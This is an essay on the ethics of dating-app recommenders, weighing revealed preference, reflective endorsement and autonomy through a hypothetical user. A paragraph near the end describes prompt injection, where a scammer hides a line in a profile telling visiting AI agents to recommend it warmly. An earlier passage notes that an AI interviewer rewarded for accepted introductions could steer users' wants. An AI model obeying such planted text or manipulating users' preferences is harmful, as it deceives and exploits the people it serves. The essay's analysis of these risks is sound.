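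Appealing to impulse isn't always harmful, either. Suppose more tempting profiles are also somewhat more valuable, so that *v̄* = 2 + 0.8*p*. Daichi's net value then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. A platform that maximised the length of his sessions would raise *p* to about 0.9, where he would view between 13 and 14 profiles and again gain nothing.

The platform in this model is designed to help its users, but it fails because it treats everything they do as evidence of what they want. Removing the profit motive therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

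The model fits dating imperfectly. It gives each profile a separate value, but most of the value of a dating app comes from the one person a user ends up meeting, who could make up for a hundred wasted evenings. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the thoughtful self is the real one. Defenders of revealed preference can point out that, in the model, System 2 decides whether to open the app. Daichi's decision to return each evening is therefore better evidence of what he wants than his decision to keep swiping. But it isn't very strong evidence, because he would still open the app at a *p* of 0.83, where he gains nothing.

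### The circularity argument

Impulse aside, there is a more basic difficulty in using people's choices to judge the system that influenced them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Under the revealed-preference standard, only Daichi's choices can show that the recommender served him well.
2. The recommender has shaped all of his choices.
3. A choice that the recommender has shaped can't independently show that it served him well.
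4. Therefore, nothing can independently show that the recommender served him well.

Evidence counts as independent here if it would probably have been different had the recommender served him badly. Denying the first premise means giving up the standard, so anyone defending the standard has to deny the second or the third.

The third premise is too strong. A cook influences what the guests eat, but clean plates are still some evidence of a good dinner, because the guests could have left the food. Likewise, Daichi can skip everyone on his list. But choices shaped by a system are weaker evidence when the system could easily have produced them without serving the user. In OkCupid's experiment, badly matched pairs with a falsely high score had conversations about as often as well-matched pairs with a falsely low one. A company that looked only at conversations would have rated the false label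 about as highly as real compatibility.

A defender of revealed preference should deny the second premise. The recommender has little influence on whom Daichi finds through the app's ordinary search, whom he asks out at work, or how he responds to profiles the app selects at random. It also has little influence on whether he is still seeing Rina six months later, even if it introduced them. These are all choices, so the defender can use them to check the recommender, as Shi and Zhang did with search.

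This reply fails if months of recommendations have changed Daichi's taste, because he would take the new taste to work with him and his choices there would no longer be independent of the recommendations. There is little evidence so far that dating apps have such strong effects, so it is reasonable to assume for now that they don't. But a company that looks only at responses to its own lists can't make this reply.

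If his taste did change, his outside choices could show the change but not whether it was good for him. His earlier choices would favour one kind of partner and his later ones another, and both would be revealed preferences. A platform that followed his latest preferences would be using real-time reward, the objective that can give it an incentive to change what people want.

### From choice to preference to welfare

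Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders lacks a coherent moral foundation. In the usual account, a recommender estimates what users prefer and then recommends items that are good for them. This account justifies recommenders by their effects on welfare and assumes that satisfying preferences is what makes people better off. But they argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. As a result, they say, most researchers have no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare and instead appeal vaguely to old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They propose an interdisciplinary research programme to develop the missing foundation.

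Dating provides examples of both gaps. A choice may fail to reflect a preference because the chooser was misled. Marketplace describes a 27-year-old woman in Chicago who matched on Hinge with a man whose profile mentioned a job. He turned out to be unemployed and shorter than he had claimed, so her like didn't show a preference for him as he really was.

Fraud is the extreme case. *Congressional probe faults Match Group* (Greig, 2026) reports that congressional investigators found that nearly 1.5 million scammers and other bad actors matched with legitimate users of Tinder and Hinge in the first nine months of 2025. The investigators also concluded that Match Group knew Tinder was more likely to show a bad actor's profile than a regular user's. Likes could help explain this, though other causes are possible. Scammers have every reason to use attractive photos and answer everybody, and a system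 that ranked people by likes and replies would show their profiles more often as a result.

The second gap is between preference and welfare. A man who always falls for partners who treat him badly may satisfy Samuelson's axiom, and an app that learned his pattern would find him more of them. Samuelson's theory, which was about demand, can produce a ranking that fits a person's choices, but consistency doesn't make the top-ranked option good for them.

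*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that two people who visit the same places may weigh the journey against their enjoyment of the destination differently, so similar behaviour doesn't imply similar welfare. Collaborative filtering on a dating app has this weakness because it treats users who like the same people as similar. Two men may like the same six women, one because he hopes to marry and the other because he enjoys flirting.

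A platform could also answer Khosrowi and Beck by dropping the claim about welfare and following Daichi's choices because they are his to make, whether or not they are good for him. That position is respectable, but the platform could no longer cite a high rate of likes as proof that it improves people's lives. It would also need some assurance that the choices were really his own.

### When success means losing a customer

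Dating companies also have a financial reason to be wary of their users' success. "A success story for a dating app is ultimately deleting it," the researcher Kathryn Coduto told Fortune (2026). Match Group warns investors in its annual report that its financial performance depends on adding users, keeping them and persuading them to pay.

Many users suspect that apps therefore hold back good matches. Whether this would be profitable depends on why people leave. Suppose each subscriber pays $20 a month. With mediocre recommendations, 2% of subscribers leave each month because they found a partner and 18% because they gave up. The average subscription then lasts 1/0.20 = 5 months and brings in $100. If better recommendations raise the share who find a partner to 10% and lower the share who give up to 8%, the average subscription lasts 5.6 months and brings in $111, so the company earns more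 by matching people well.

If 13% still give up, the average subscription lasts only 4.3 months and brings in $87, so the company has an incentive to hold back the better recommendations. But happy couples also attract new customers. With the better recommendations, 43% of subscribers eventually leave with a partner, compared with 10% before. The company would recover the lost $13 if each additional couple brought in about $39 of new business. Match Group notes that users' success attracts others by word of mouth and that people can switch apps easily. Hinge, one of its brands, advertises itself as "designed to be deleted".

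In 2025 Match Group focused more on improving outcomes for users, particularly women. It told investors that some of the features meant to do this had reduced both revenue and user numbers, though it expects them to pay off eventually. This is evidence that better outcomes can cost a company money, at least in the short run, and that a company will sometimes accept the cost.

Platforms openly withhold useful information. Tinder, for example, charges users to see who has already liked them. In the heart-icon trial on another platform, a similar feature led to more matches for both sexes. Tinder's free users are therefore probably getting fewer matches than it could give them, although the gain might be smaller if everyone had the feature.

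No court or published trial seems to have established that any platform hides someone's best candidates to keep them single. This would be hard to detect, because an auditor would need to know what the system was maximising as well as whom it delayed. The algorithm that Rios and colleagues tested, for example, sometimes delayed showing a user somebody who had already liked them, to increase the total number of matches. Companies may also neglect good matches without hiding them. In Çeldir's simulation, choosing which women to show men to maximise revenue produced far fewer matches than choosing them to maximise matches, because the platform earned money from messages.

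The best-known lawsuit was more about addiction than withheld matches. In February 2024, six users sued Match Group in a federal court in California and sought to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. Their complaint, quoted by Fortune (2024), alleged that the company's business model depended on "fomenting dating app addiction that drives expensive subscriptions and perpetual use". They also alleged that the company presented its apps as effective tools for finding relationships while secretly doing all it could to keep subscribers on them. Top Class Actions (2024) reports that Match Group called the claims "preposterous" because countless people had started relationships through its apps and then deleted the apps.

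No court decided who was right, because the apps' terms of service required users to take disputes to arbitration. A magistrate judge sent the case to arbitration on 5 December 2024 (Whitford, 2024, *Match Group addictive design lawsuit should be arbitrated, US judge says*). The court case has since ended, according to MLex (2025, *Match Group addictive design litigation terminated in US following arbitration ruling*).

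Other legal actions do not settle the question either. In September 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, announced that Match Group had agreed to pay $14 million over misleading guarantees, locked accounts and difficult cancellations. Law360's *Match.com Omits That Best Matches Cost Extra, Suit Says* describes a proposed class action in New York, in which a user alleges that Match.com attracts subscribers by advertising their "most compatible" matches without first disclosing that these cost extra. If that is true, selling the best matches separately gives the site a reason to leave them out of the basic subscription, but not a reason to keep users single.

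### Rewarding relationships instead of swipes

A platform could keep the revealed-preference standard but count choices more meaningful than a swipe, such as going on a second date or starting a relationship. These choices take more effort and leave more time for thought, so counting them partly answers the objection about impulse. It would also expose most scammers.

Successful relationships are rare, which makes it difficult for an app to learn from them. Suppose Daichi gets 0.35 mutual likes a day from 25 recommendations, as in the CoupLink simulation. If one in ten mutual likes led to a date and one in twenty dates led to a relationship, he would need about 570 days and 14,000 profiles to find one relationship. He would then have left the app, which could no longer use what it had learned about him to serve him. It could combine data from many couples, but that would bring back the problem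 of judging him by other people's choices.

The open problems that Stray and colleagues list for recommenders in general include optimising for long-term outcomes, finding out what effects a recommender causes, and using feedback other than behaviour. A dating app could ask people after a date whether they were glad they went, but the happiest users may delete the app without replying. It could also predict relationships from early signs such as long conversations, but the system would then be rewarded for long conversations even between people who enjoy writing to each other and never meet.

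Relationships are also an imperfect goal. Some users want something casual, and some relationships are bad for the people in them. An app that was rewarded when couples formed could do well by favouring people who settle quickly, or by teaching users to expect less. The company would still have an incentive to influence users, but its goal would be closer to what most of them came for.

The travel paper suggests the more modest change of making no recommendation when one would probably leave the user worse off. Coffee Meets Bagel could have followed this rule by sending nothing on days when its best candidate was unlikely to be worth an evening. Few companies would be eager to do this, because users would have less reason to open the app.

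### Correcting for who was shown

Another fix is to adjust the data on people's choices for which profiles they were shown. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each like by the probability that the app would have shown the user that person, so a like for someone the app rarely shows counts for more.

Suppose the woman on Coffee Meets Bagel could in principle meet 200 men from her own group and 800 others. Over 100 days the app sends her 80 of the first and 20 of the second, choosing at random within each group. She likes 24 and 6 of them:

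| | Men available | Chance of being shown | Likes | Likes ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own group | 200 | 0.4 | 24 | 60 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 0.025 | 6 | 240 |

Judging by the raw likes, 80% of the men she wants are from her own group. After the correction, the figure is 20%, the same as that group's share of the men available, so she had no racial preference, just as she said.

The method has limits. Each like for a man outside her group counts as 40, so one impulsive swipe would noticeably change the estimate. Real apps don't choose at random within groups, so they would have to know the probability of showing each person. Most importantly, the method can't correct for people who had no chance of being shown. The woman in the real case appears to have been shown only men from her own background, so no calculation could have recovered what she thought of other men unless the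 app had first shown her some.

Even a perfect correction removes only the menu effect. If a woman comes to prefer one kind of man after a year of seeing such men on an app, her likes for them count as much as if she had always preferred them.

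## Reflective endorsement as the standard

Suppose Daichi joined a dating app hoping to meet someone who shared his outlook on life. The app mostly showed him women with striking photos, and after a year he likes nearly all of them and skips almost everyone else. He has been on eleven dates with these women, and on most he had little to say. He wishes he were drawn to other people but keeps choosing the same kind.

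If a user keeps choosing profiles with striking photos, a recommender that follows his choices will keep showing him such profiles. Under a standard of reflective endorsement, it would serve the preferences he approves of after informed thought, which may differ from the ones he acts on.

### Wanting to want someone else

The idea that people have wants about their own wants owes much to a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Lecture notes from Pomona College set out his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as write to Mio, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug. If he also wanted the craving to move him to act, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

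Daichi has a second-order volition, because he wants his interest in women who share his outlook to decide whom he writes to. He resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes a drug but wishes he didn't act on his craving. A willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. All three take the drug, and three men like them on a dating app could have identical records of likes. To tell them apart, a platform would need to know what they think of their own choices.

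The Pomona notes also raise the question of why we should stop at second-order desires. Daichi might wish that he worried less about whom he is attracted to, which is a third-order desire, and he could have a fourth-order desire about that wish. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt, in his later articles, put more weight on whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of these desires rather than others. Such identification would end the regress for someone who has made up his mind, but many people are ambivalent about whom they want.

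A second-order desire can also be less trustworthy than the first-order desire it opposes. A man brought up to be ashamed of his attraction to men may wish he didn't have it, though acting on it would make him freer. An app that served his second-order desire would show him women. Reflective endorsement avoids this result only if the reflection has to be informed, so the standard depends heavily on what "informed" means.

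### What a fully informed person would want

Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person. Two other American philosophers, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, explained what is good for people in terms of what they would want if they were well informed.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he named cognitive psychotherapy. To test his desire, Daichi would go over his eleven dates in detail and learn how similar relationships had turned out for others. If the desire survived, it would be rational in Brandt's sense even if the app had started it. The ashamed man would learn how gay men actually live, and his shame might well fade.

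Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, which can differ from what the informed version would want for themselves. If Daichi knew how every first date would end, he would have no reason to go on most of them. But this informed Daichi could still want the real Daichi, who doesn't know, to go out and meet people.

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to recommenders in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*. They define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. Their example is social media users who deplore the angry tone of online debate but keep reading and sharing angry posts. Daichi may fall short on all three conditions, since he doesn't know how the app chose the women he sees, sees few of any other kind, and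 swipes quickly.

### Three times to ask

The standard gives different answers depending on when Daichi does the endorsing.

Suppose the app had asked Daichi on the day he joined whether he would mind if a year of its lists left him caring more about looks. He would have said yes, and the app should then have avoided those lists. This standard differs from scoring everything by his initial preferences, because he could have welcomed the change. For example, a man who had been hurt several times by the same kind of partner might ask an app to widen his taste. But on his first day, Daichi knows less about himself and the women on the app than he will later.

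After a year, the user has more experience to draw on. He regrets his taste, so the app should stop serving it. If he were proud of it instead, his approval would count in favour of the lists that produced it, even though he would have refused them at the start. A company that scored its recommender by users' approval at the end would then have much the same incentive as one that scored it by final reward.

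The third possibility is to ask what he would approve of if he knew how the lists had affected him, had met many other women, and had thought about it calmly. Under this version, neither his first-day refusal nor his later approval is final.

| When he judges | If he now regrets his taste | If he is now glad of it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lists | The app shouldn't produce it | The app shouldn't produce it |
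| After a year | The app should stop serving it | The app should serve it |
| Under ideal conditions | Depends on whether the regret would survive | Depends on whether the approval would survive |

The ideal version seems the best of the three in principle but the hardest to use, because nobody can interview the ideal Daichi. Someone at the company would have to guess his answers, and a designer who thinks men care too much about looks will find it easy to believe that an informed Daichi would agree.

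### Approval that the app helped to produce

If a year of the recommender's lists can change Daichi's taste, it may also change what he thinks of his taste. People often come to accept what they have, and Zhao and colleagues cited evidence that people lower their stated ideals when a partner falls short of them. The recommender would then have helped produce the approval that was supposed to be used to judge it.

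Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that meta-preferences can change but are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, while a chronic illness might change both. But Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could try to change the meta-preferences themselves, and so gain permission for its other changes to what people want. They consider it an open question how easily it could do this.

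The trial proposed earlier, in which two groups see different shares of hikers for eight weeks, could help answer this question. At the end, the researchers could also ask everyone how content they are with what attracts them. If the group that saw more hikers approved more strongly of wanting a hiker, the lists would have affected endorsement as well as taste.

Even so, their approval wouldn't be worthless. Nobody decides alone what to approve of in themselves, since parents, friends and novels influence it too. It seems more useful to ask whether Daichi would still approve after learning where his approval came from. The app could tell him that 80% of the women it showed him had professional photos, compared with 30% of the women available. If he says he is still glad to have discovered this about himself, that is better evidence than approval he gave without knowing this. It isn't conclusive,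 since a man who learned to like strong coffee from his father doesn't stop liking it when reminded of that.

### Wants that shrink to fit the list

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for what happens when people stop wanting what they can't get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose the app rarely shows Daichi women who share his outlook, and the few he writes to don't reply. Some months later he says that such women would probably be dull. He is sincere, so asking whether he endorses his taste won't reveal that he adapted it to what he could get.

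Elster distinguished this process, which happens without the person noticing, from learning and from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible. Someone who has tried two ways of life and prefers one should keep preferring it when the options change, while an adaptive preference tends to switch back. A platform could test for this by showing Daichi more women who share his outlook and have already liked him for a month. If his old interest returned, his indifference was probably adaptive. If it didn't, he might have learned something about himself, or the adaptation might have become a habit, and the platform couldn't tell which from this test.

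Some adaptation is sensible, though. Most men who want only the most popular women will be happier if they come to want someone else. The "richer set of options" in Lazar and colleagues' definition can't include people who would turn Daichi down, and no app could supply them. He has a stronger complaint if the app created the shortage, for example by ranking women like Rina low because they log in less often.

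### Experiences that change the person judging them

Suppose Rina has a six-year-old son, and Daichi, who has no children, skips her for that reason. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices are hard to make rationally because they lead to experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example in *Transformative Experience* (2014) is having a first child, and becoming a stepfather could be similar. When Daichi skips Rina, he doesn't know what being a stepfather would be like for him. If he became one, he might be devoted to the boy and glad he had changed his mind, but he would be judging by values that the experience gave him.

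Ideal conditions don't obviously help. A fully informed Daichi would have to know from experience both what it is like to raise Rina's son and what it is like never to have done so. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could have all such knowledge at once, because some experiences depend on not having had others. First love, for example, would be different for a man who remembered first loves from a dozen other lives.

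Most recommendations don't change anyone this deeply, and daters can often approach a big change in stages. Daichi could spend a few Saturdays with Rina and her son and talk to some stepfathers before deciding. Paul herself suggests that people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover who they would become, instead of predicting how much they would enjoy it. Daichi can answer that question in advance, and his answer would be a preference about being changed.

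### Giving weight to earlier and later selves

Perhaps neither the earlier nor the later Daichi should have the final say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who have to decide together. Each self scores an option, and the option's value is a weighted average of those scores.

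Consider only the present and future selves. If the app keeps showing Daichi striking photos, he will end up with a partner his present self scores at 2 and his changed future self at 9. If it shows him women who share his outlook, he won't change, and both selves will score the result at 6. With a weight of *w* on the present self, the striking photos are worth 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 7*w*, while shared outlook is always worth 6:

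| Weight on his present self | Striking photos | Shared outlook | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 6 | Shared outlook |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 | Shared outlook |
| 0.4 | 6.2 | 6 | Striking photos |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 6 | Striking photos |

The better choice changes at *w* = 3/7, or about 0.43. Counting a past self can change it too. Suppose the present self has a weight of 0.4, and 0.1 of the future self's 0.6 goes to a past self who also scores the striking partner at 2. The striking partner's weighted score is then 5.5, and the partner with a shared outlook is once again the better choice if the past self scores that partner at 6.

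The sums assume that a 9 from one self and a 6 from another measure satisfaction on the same scale, but the future Daichi may be more enthusiastic about everything. If his 9 equals a 7 on his present scale, the photos are worth only 5.0 at a weight of 0.4. The theory also leaves a lot of freedom in setting the weights, so a company that set them for its users could justify almost any list.

As with ParetoUD, some of the weight goes to a self who will exist only if the app creates him, so weighting future selves heavily can bring back the influence incentive. A weight of 0.8 on the present self would prevent this here, since even a perfect 10 from the future self would give the photos a combined score of only 3.6. That weight would also rule out many changes that people are later grateful for.

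### Consent to being changed

Ashton and Franklin argue that a designer can't tell good influence from bad without knowing users' meta-preferences. They find the reasoning behind Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts promising, but object that some users welcome such shifts. A designer can know what caused a shift in Daichi's taste without knowing whether he minds it.

They sort preferences by whether a person likes having them. The dating examples here are invented:

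| | He is drawn to this kind of person | He is put off by this kind of person |
|---|---|---|
| He likes this about himself | "Righteous pleasure": he falls for kind women and is glad of it | "Righteous hatred": he can't stand people who are rude to waiters and is glad of it |
| He dislikes this about himself | "Guilty pleasure": he falls for striking photos and wishes he didn't | "Guilty hatred": he loses interest in women who earn more than he does and wishes he didn't |

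People can dislike a want without wanting to lose it, and many have guilty pleasures they would be sorry to give up. Ashton and Franklin therefore treat wishes about one's future preferences separately. One of them gives himself as an example, since he dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing a whole cuisine. A recommender could wrong someone with such wishes by changing their tastes against their wishes, or by trapping them in tastes they are trying to leave. Daichi's app may have done the first and is now doing the second.

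People also care how a change comes about. Daichi might be happy to grow fonder of older women by meeting some, but object if the app caused the same change by falsely telling him that they had liked him. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effects on users could describe them and ask permission beforehand, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers what a film contains. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If someone has watched several 1970s musicals but says they aren't really to his taste, the system can treat those viewings as an anomaly.

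A dating app could send Daichi a monthly tally: "You liked 70% of women with professional photos and 10% of the others. Would you like to see more women with professional photos, fewer, or about the same number?" It could also ask whether he would like his taste to change. His answers would show whether he enjoys this taste as a guilty pleasure or wants help changing it.

To get this kind of consent, the app would have to predict how its lists will change a user's taste. Platforms can estimate whether he will like a particular profile tomorrow, but nobody has measured how much a year of striking photos changes a man's taste, so any warning would be a guess. Users can also ignore the app's questions. Lazar and colleagues note that only a small minority of people use the controls recommenders already offer, and admit there is no easy way to give users more say without giving them more work.

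People may also give wrong answers that flatter them, as some men did about race in Ma and Gajos's experiment. And they can approve of a want without having it. Since stated ideals predict attraction only weakly, an app that served only the wants Daichi endorses might send him on dates with women he thinks he ought to like. It would probably do better to start with the women he is likely to be attracted to and use his endorsement to choose among them.

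### Apps that interview their users

Several companies now use conversations to find out what people want. On the dating app Known, an AI matchmaker calls each new user for an interview. *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) reports that the interview lasts about 30 minutes and covers jobs, hobbies, past relationships, religion and ideal partners. Users don't swipe. When Known finds a match, the two people can pay $15 to meet, and the app chooses the time and the restaurant. They can't message each other until the morning of the date.

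According to The Next Web's *Bumble's AI assistant Bee will learn what you want from a relationship* (2026), Bee privately asks users about their values, goals, communication style and lifestyle, then introduces two people with a summary of why they suit each other. Bee was still in internal testing in March 2026. Tinder's Chemistry feature asks users personal questions and accesses their camera roll. In India, the app Wavelength has an AI voice describe matches to users before they see any photos (SEXTECHGUIDE, *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)*, 2026).

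In June 2025, Hinge founder Justin McLeod told Fortune (2025) that he imagined AI as a coach or matchmaker that helps people understand themselves. That December he stepped down as chief executive to start a matchmaking service called Overtone. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) quotes his promise that it will have no "opaque, algorithmic feeds trained on split-second impulses", which is close to the argument for reflective endorsement. As of August 2026, Overtone had not launched, and the company had said little about how it would work except that it would use voice and audio, AI, and "relationship science". DatingNews (2026) adds that McLeod wants AI to choose the matches and people to do the talking. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn's Modern-day Cyrano* (2026) reports roughly the reverse among daters who already use AI, most commonly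 to draft and interpret messages.

The press reports contain only individual stories about whether the interviews work. Erica Solberg, a 32-year-old in San Diego, told reporters that she might have rejected her first match from Known if she had seen him on Hinge, though they turned out to have a lot in common. They didn't meet again, but she talked with her second match for four hours and went on another date with him. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping* (2026) reports that Marie Lansley, in San Francisco, was matched with a man who wasn't her type, and she didn't want to pay to meet him.

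Solberg's first match illustrates what an interview might add, because she met someone she would have excluded when swiping. But neither woman's story shows whether Known had identified the wants she would endorse. Lansley may have turned down a man who matched all the wants she endorses, or the interview may have produced a wrong account of what she wants.

A user's approval of an AI's summary of what they want wouldn't show that the summary is accurate, since Agudo and Matute's participants were easily persuaded by a fake personality report. A better test would be to show each user three summaries a week after their interview, one from their own interview and two from other users', and ask which described what they wanted. If the summaries were too generic to tell users apart, about a third of users would pick their own by chance.

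### How an interviewer can lead

An interview can influence the wants it is meant to record. When Lansley told Known's AI voice that she was looking for a serious relationship, it replied, "Divorced at 36. Yeah, you're not here to waste time." The voice had added the idea that she was in a hurry. Some people would correct that. Others might go along with it and answer the next question more briskly, and the app would end up with a consistent picture of an impatient woman, a picture it had partly suggested itself.

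A company could test whether its interviewer leads users by randomly varying the interviewer's replies. Half the users who said they wanted something serious would hear a remark about not wasting time, and half would hear only their own words repeated. If the first group later said they wanted to settle down sooner than the second group did, the remark had led them.

The choice of questions also matters. If an interviewer asks Daichi about careers and never about humour, he may come away thinking that a partner's career is important to him. The company also has a reason to prefer some answers to others. Suppose an app has many ambitious users and few funny ones, and rewards its AI whenever someone accepts an introduction. The AI could improve its score by finding better matches or by steering Daichi towards wanting an ambitious partner, so a system designed to ask people what they want would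 have an influence incentive.

Known's AI analyses hesitations, intonation and laughter as well as words. If Daichi pauses before saying that he wants children, he might doubt it, or he might be thinking of an old girlfriend. An app that gave the pause more weight than the answer would again be inferring what he wants from his behaviour, and from weaker evidence than a like. The summaries that Known and Bee attach to their matches could also produce a belief effect, as OkCupid's false scores did.

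Interviews have one advantage over a log of likes because the user can dispute the app's conclusions. If the app wrote down what it thought Daichi wanted and let him edit it, he could cross out "values ambition" and explain that he only said it because the app asked. Bumble also plans to let previous matches give anonymous feedback on what went wrong. That could bring users closer to informed reflection by telling them things about their dates that they couldn't have known when they chose them.

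### An agent that recommends on the user's behalf

Lazar and colleagues, writing about social media and news, go further and propose letting a language model take over recommendation altogether. They object that today's recommenders depend on mass surveillance, concentrate power in a few companies, infer what people want too narrowly from behaviour, and weaken people's control over their own attention. Their agent would instead search the web for material and rank it using a description of the user's preferences in ordinary language. The user could read and edit the description, and ask the agent why it had recommended something. *CTRL-Rec* (2025), on controlling recommenders in natural language, and *AgentRecommender* (2026), on agents that customise recommendations from the user's side, both cite the proposal.

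Daichi could tell such an agent, "I keep going for striking photos and I'd like to stop. Show me a few if you must, but mostly people I could talk to." He couldn't convey that through likes, because it is about which of his likes to ignore. The agent could also treat some wishes, such as wanting children, as nearly absolute and others as mild. Lazar and colleagues suggest this distinction as a way to improve models of users' values.

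Lazar and colleagues acknowledge the objection that language models have not yet been shown to model one person's values stably over a long period. In response, they cite research in which written profiles of users' preferences performed about as well as matrix factorisation, a common form of collaborative filtering, and other work in which models learned concise profiles from conversation. The first result is encouraging about accuracy, but it is evidence only that the profiles can predict what people will choose or rate highly. To show that the profiles capture endorsed wants, researchers would need to compare them with what users say after they have had time and information to reconsider. Lazar and colleagues also concede that a model's stated reasoning isn't perfectly faithful to how it reached its answer, so users can't rely entirely on the agent's explanations.

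The proposal is also less attractive for dating than for news. An agent can gather articles from many sites, but most people looking for a partner have put their profiles on a dating platform, which has little reason to let outside agents search them. A scammer could also hide a line in a profile telling every visiting agent to recommend it warmly. Lazar and colleagues warn that no current language model is immune to this kind of attack, called prompt injection, in which instructions in the text a model reads hijack it. The agent would already know what Daichi is ashamed of wanting and what he hopes to want instead, and that information would be useful to a scammer.

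A dating company could avoid the access problem by running the agent itself. Lazar and colleagues think the more accurate such a model of a person becomes, the more important it is that the person controls it, and they warn that agents could give technology companies finer control over people's lives. Bumble has said that members' control of their data is central to its assistant, Bee, but when it announced Bee it had not published what data the assistant would keep, how the company would use that data to train models, or how members could opt out.

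## Autonomy as the standard

Suppose Daichi now prefers women who hike and is glad he does. He then learns that the company behind his app was promoting a series of hiking events, and that for three months the app falsely told him hikers were unusually likely to reply. He still likes hikers and thinks the preference is a good one, but he feels that the company tricked him into it. If the app follows his choices, it will keep showing him hikers. It will do the same under reflective endorsement, because he still approves of the preference. Neither standard addresses his complaint, which is about how he acquired it.

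An autonomy standard judges how a want formed and leaves its content to the person. If Daichi became attracted to sarcastic women over ten years of knowingly dating them, he may wish he weren't, but the attraction could still meet the standard because nobody else instilled it in him.

### The history of a want

The philosopher John Christman proposed a historical test of autonomy in 1991. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they paid attention to how it was developing and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted had they paid attention. The lack of resistance also mustn't be due to anything that hampered their ability to reflect, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. In later work, Christman asked whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reviewing its history.

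To apply the test, we would show Daichi how his taste for hikers developed, including the false reply rates, and ask whether he would have agreed to that process. He would say no, but he would probably not object if he had seen many hikers only because many live near him.

In Christman's test, he judges how he came to have his taste. Informed endorsement also involved telling him where his taste came from, but to help him decide whether he approved of the taste.

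The test has two practical weaknesses. A user who has spent years on dating apps may have come to think that all of them mislead users, and so not object to the false reply rates. Christman's second condition might rule out that lack of objection, but someone would have to tell resignation from acceptance. Users can also react differently to the same treatment, and a company with a million users can't have each one review how every want developed. It needs rules about which practices to avoid, and an account of manipulation is more useful for writing them.

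### Two accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) repeats an example from that paper, a leaked Facebook strategy document about detecting when young people feel "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Advertisers could then have reached them at those moments. A dating company could do something similar by offering a paid upgrade whenever a user seems lonely.

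The philosopher Michael Klenk offers the main rival account in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022). He argues that manipulation needn't be hidden. A manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see what reasons they have. For example, a man who makes his girlfriend feel guilty for going out without him may do it openly.

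The accounts also differ over automated systems. A recommender might learn by trial and error to show certain faces repeatedly because this raises likes, though nobody at the company planned it. It is hard to say who intended that influence. Klenk's account covers this case more easily because the company let its system optimize for likes without caring whether the lists helped users judge one another.

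### Five practices compared

The table applies the three accounts to practices that a dating app might use:

| Practice | Would the user reject how the want formed? (Christman) | Is it hidden influence? (Susser and colleagues) | Is it careless influence? (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering profiles | Only if he would object to the reason for the order | Only if the order secretly exploits a weakness | Yes, if the company cares only about activity |
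| Honest match score | No | No | Only if the company doesn't care whether it informs |
| False match score | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |
| Repeating a face | Depends on the user | Yes, if the company does it covertly to increase liking | Yes, if the company cares only about likes |
| Daily limit | Rarely | No, if the app announces it | Yes, if the aim is to make users impatient enough to pay |

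Every list has some order, so ordering can't be objectionable in itself. Daichi probably wouldn't mind that women who log in often come first, but he would mind if the company held back the women he would like most until the last week of his subscription. Placing a very attractive profile just before each one the company wanted to promote would also be hidden influence, because few users know that one face affects how they judge the next.

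An honest match score gives users evidence if it means what they think it means. It could still be manipulative on Klenk's account, for example if a company tested several badges and kept the accurate one only because it drew the most clicks. The company was careless, but calling this manipulation seems too harsh, since users received true and useful information.

A false score is objectionable on all three accounts, whether or not it influences the user's choice. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, distinguish governing oneself from having the right to be treated as able to do so. If OkCupid had told Daichi that a bad match was a 90% match and he had ignored the number, he would have kept control of his choice, but the company would still have wronged him.

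Repeated exposure is harder to judge. People often grow fond of neighbours and colleagues partly because they see them every day, and few feel alienated from those friendships when they learn why. Some users would feel the same about liking a woman the app had shown them five times. Under the hidden-influence account, which focuses on what the company did, the company manipulates Daichi if it keeps showing him Rina to make him like her, because he can see the repetition but not its purpose. It doesn't manipulate him if she keeps appearing because few women live nearby.

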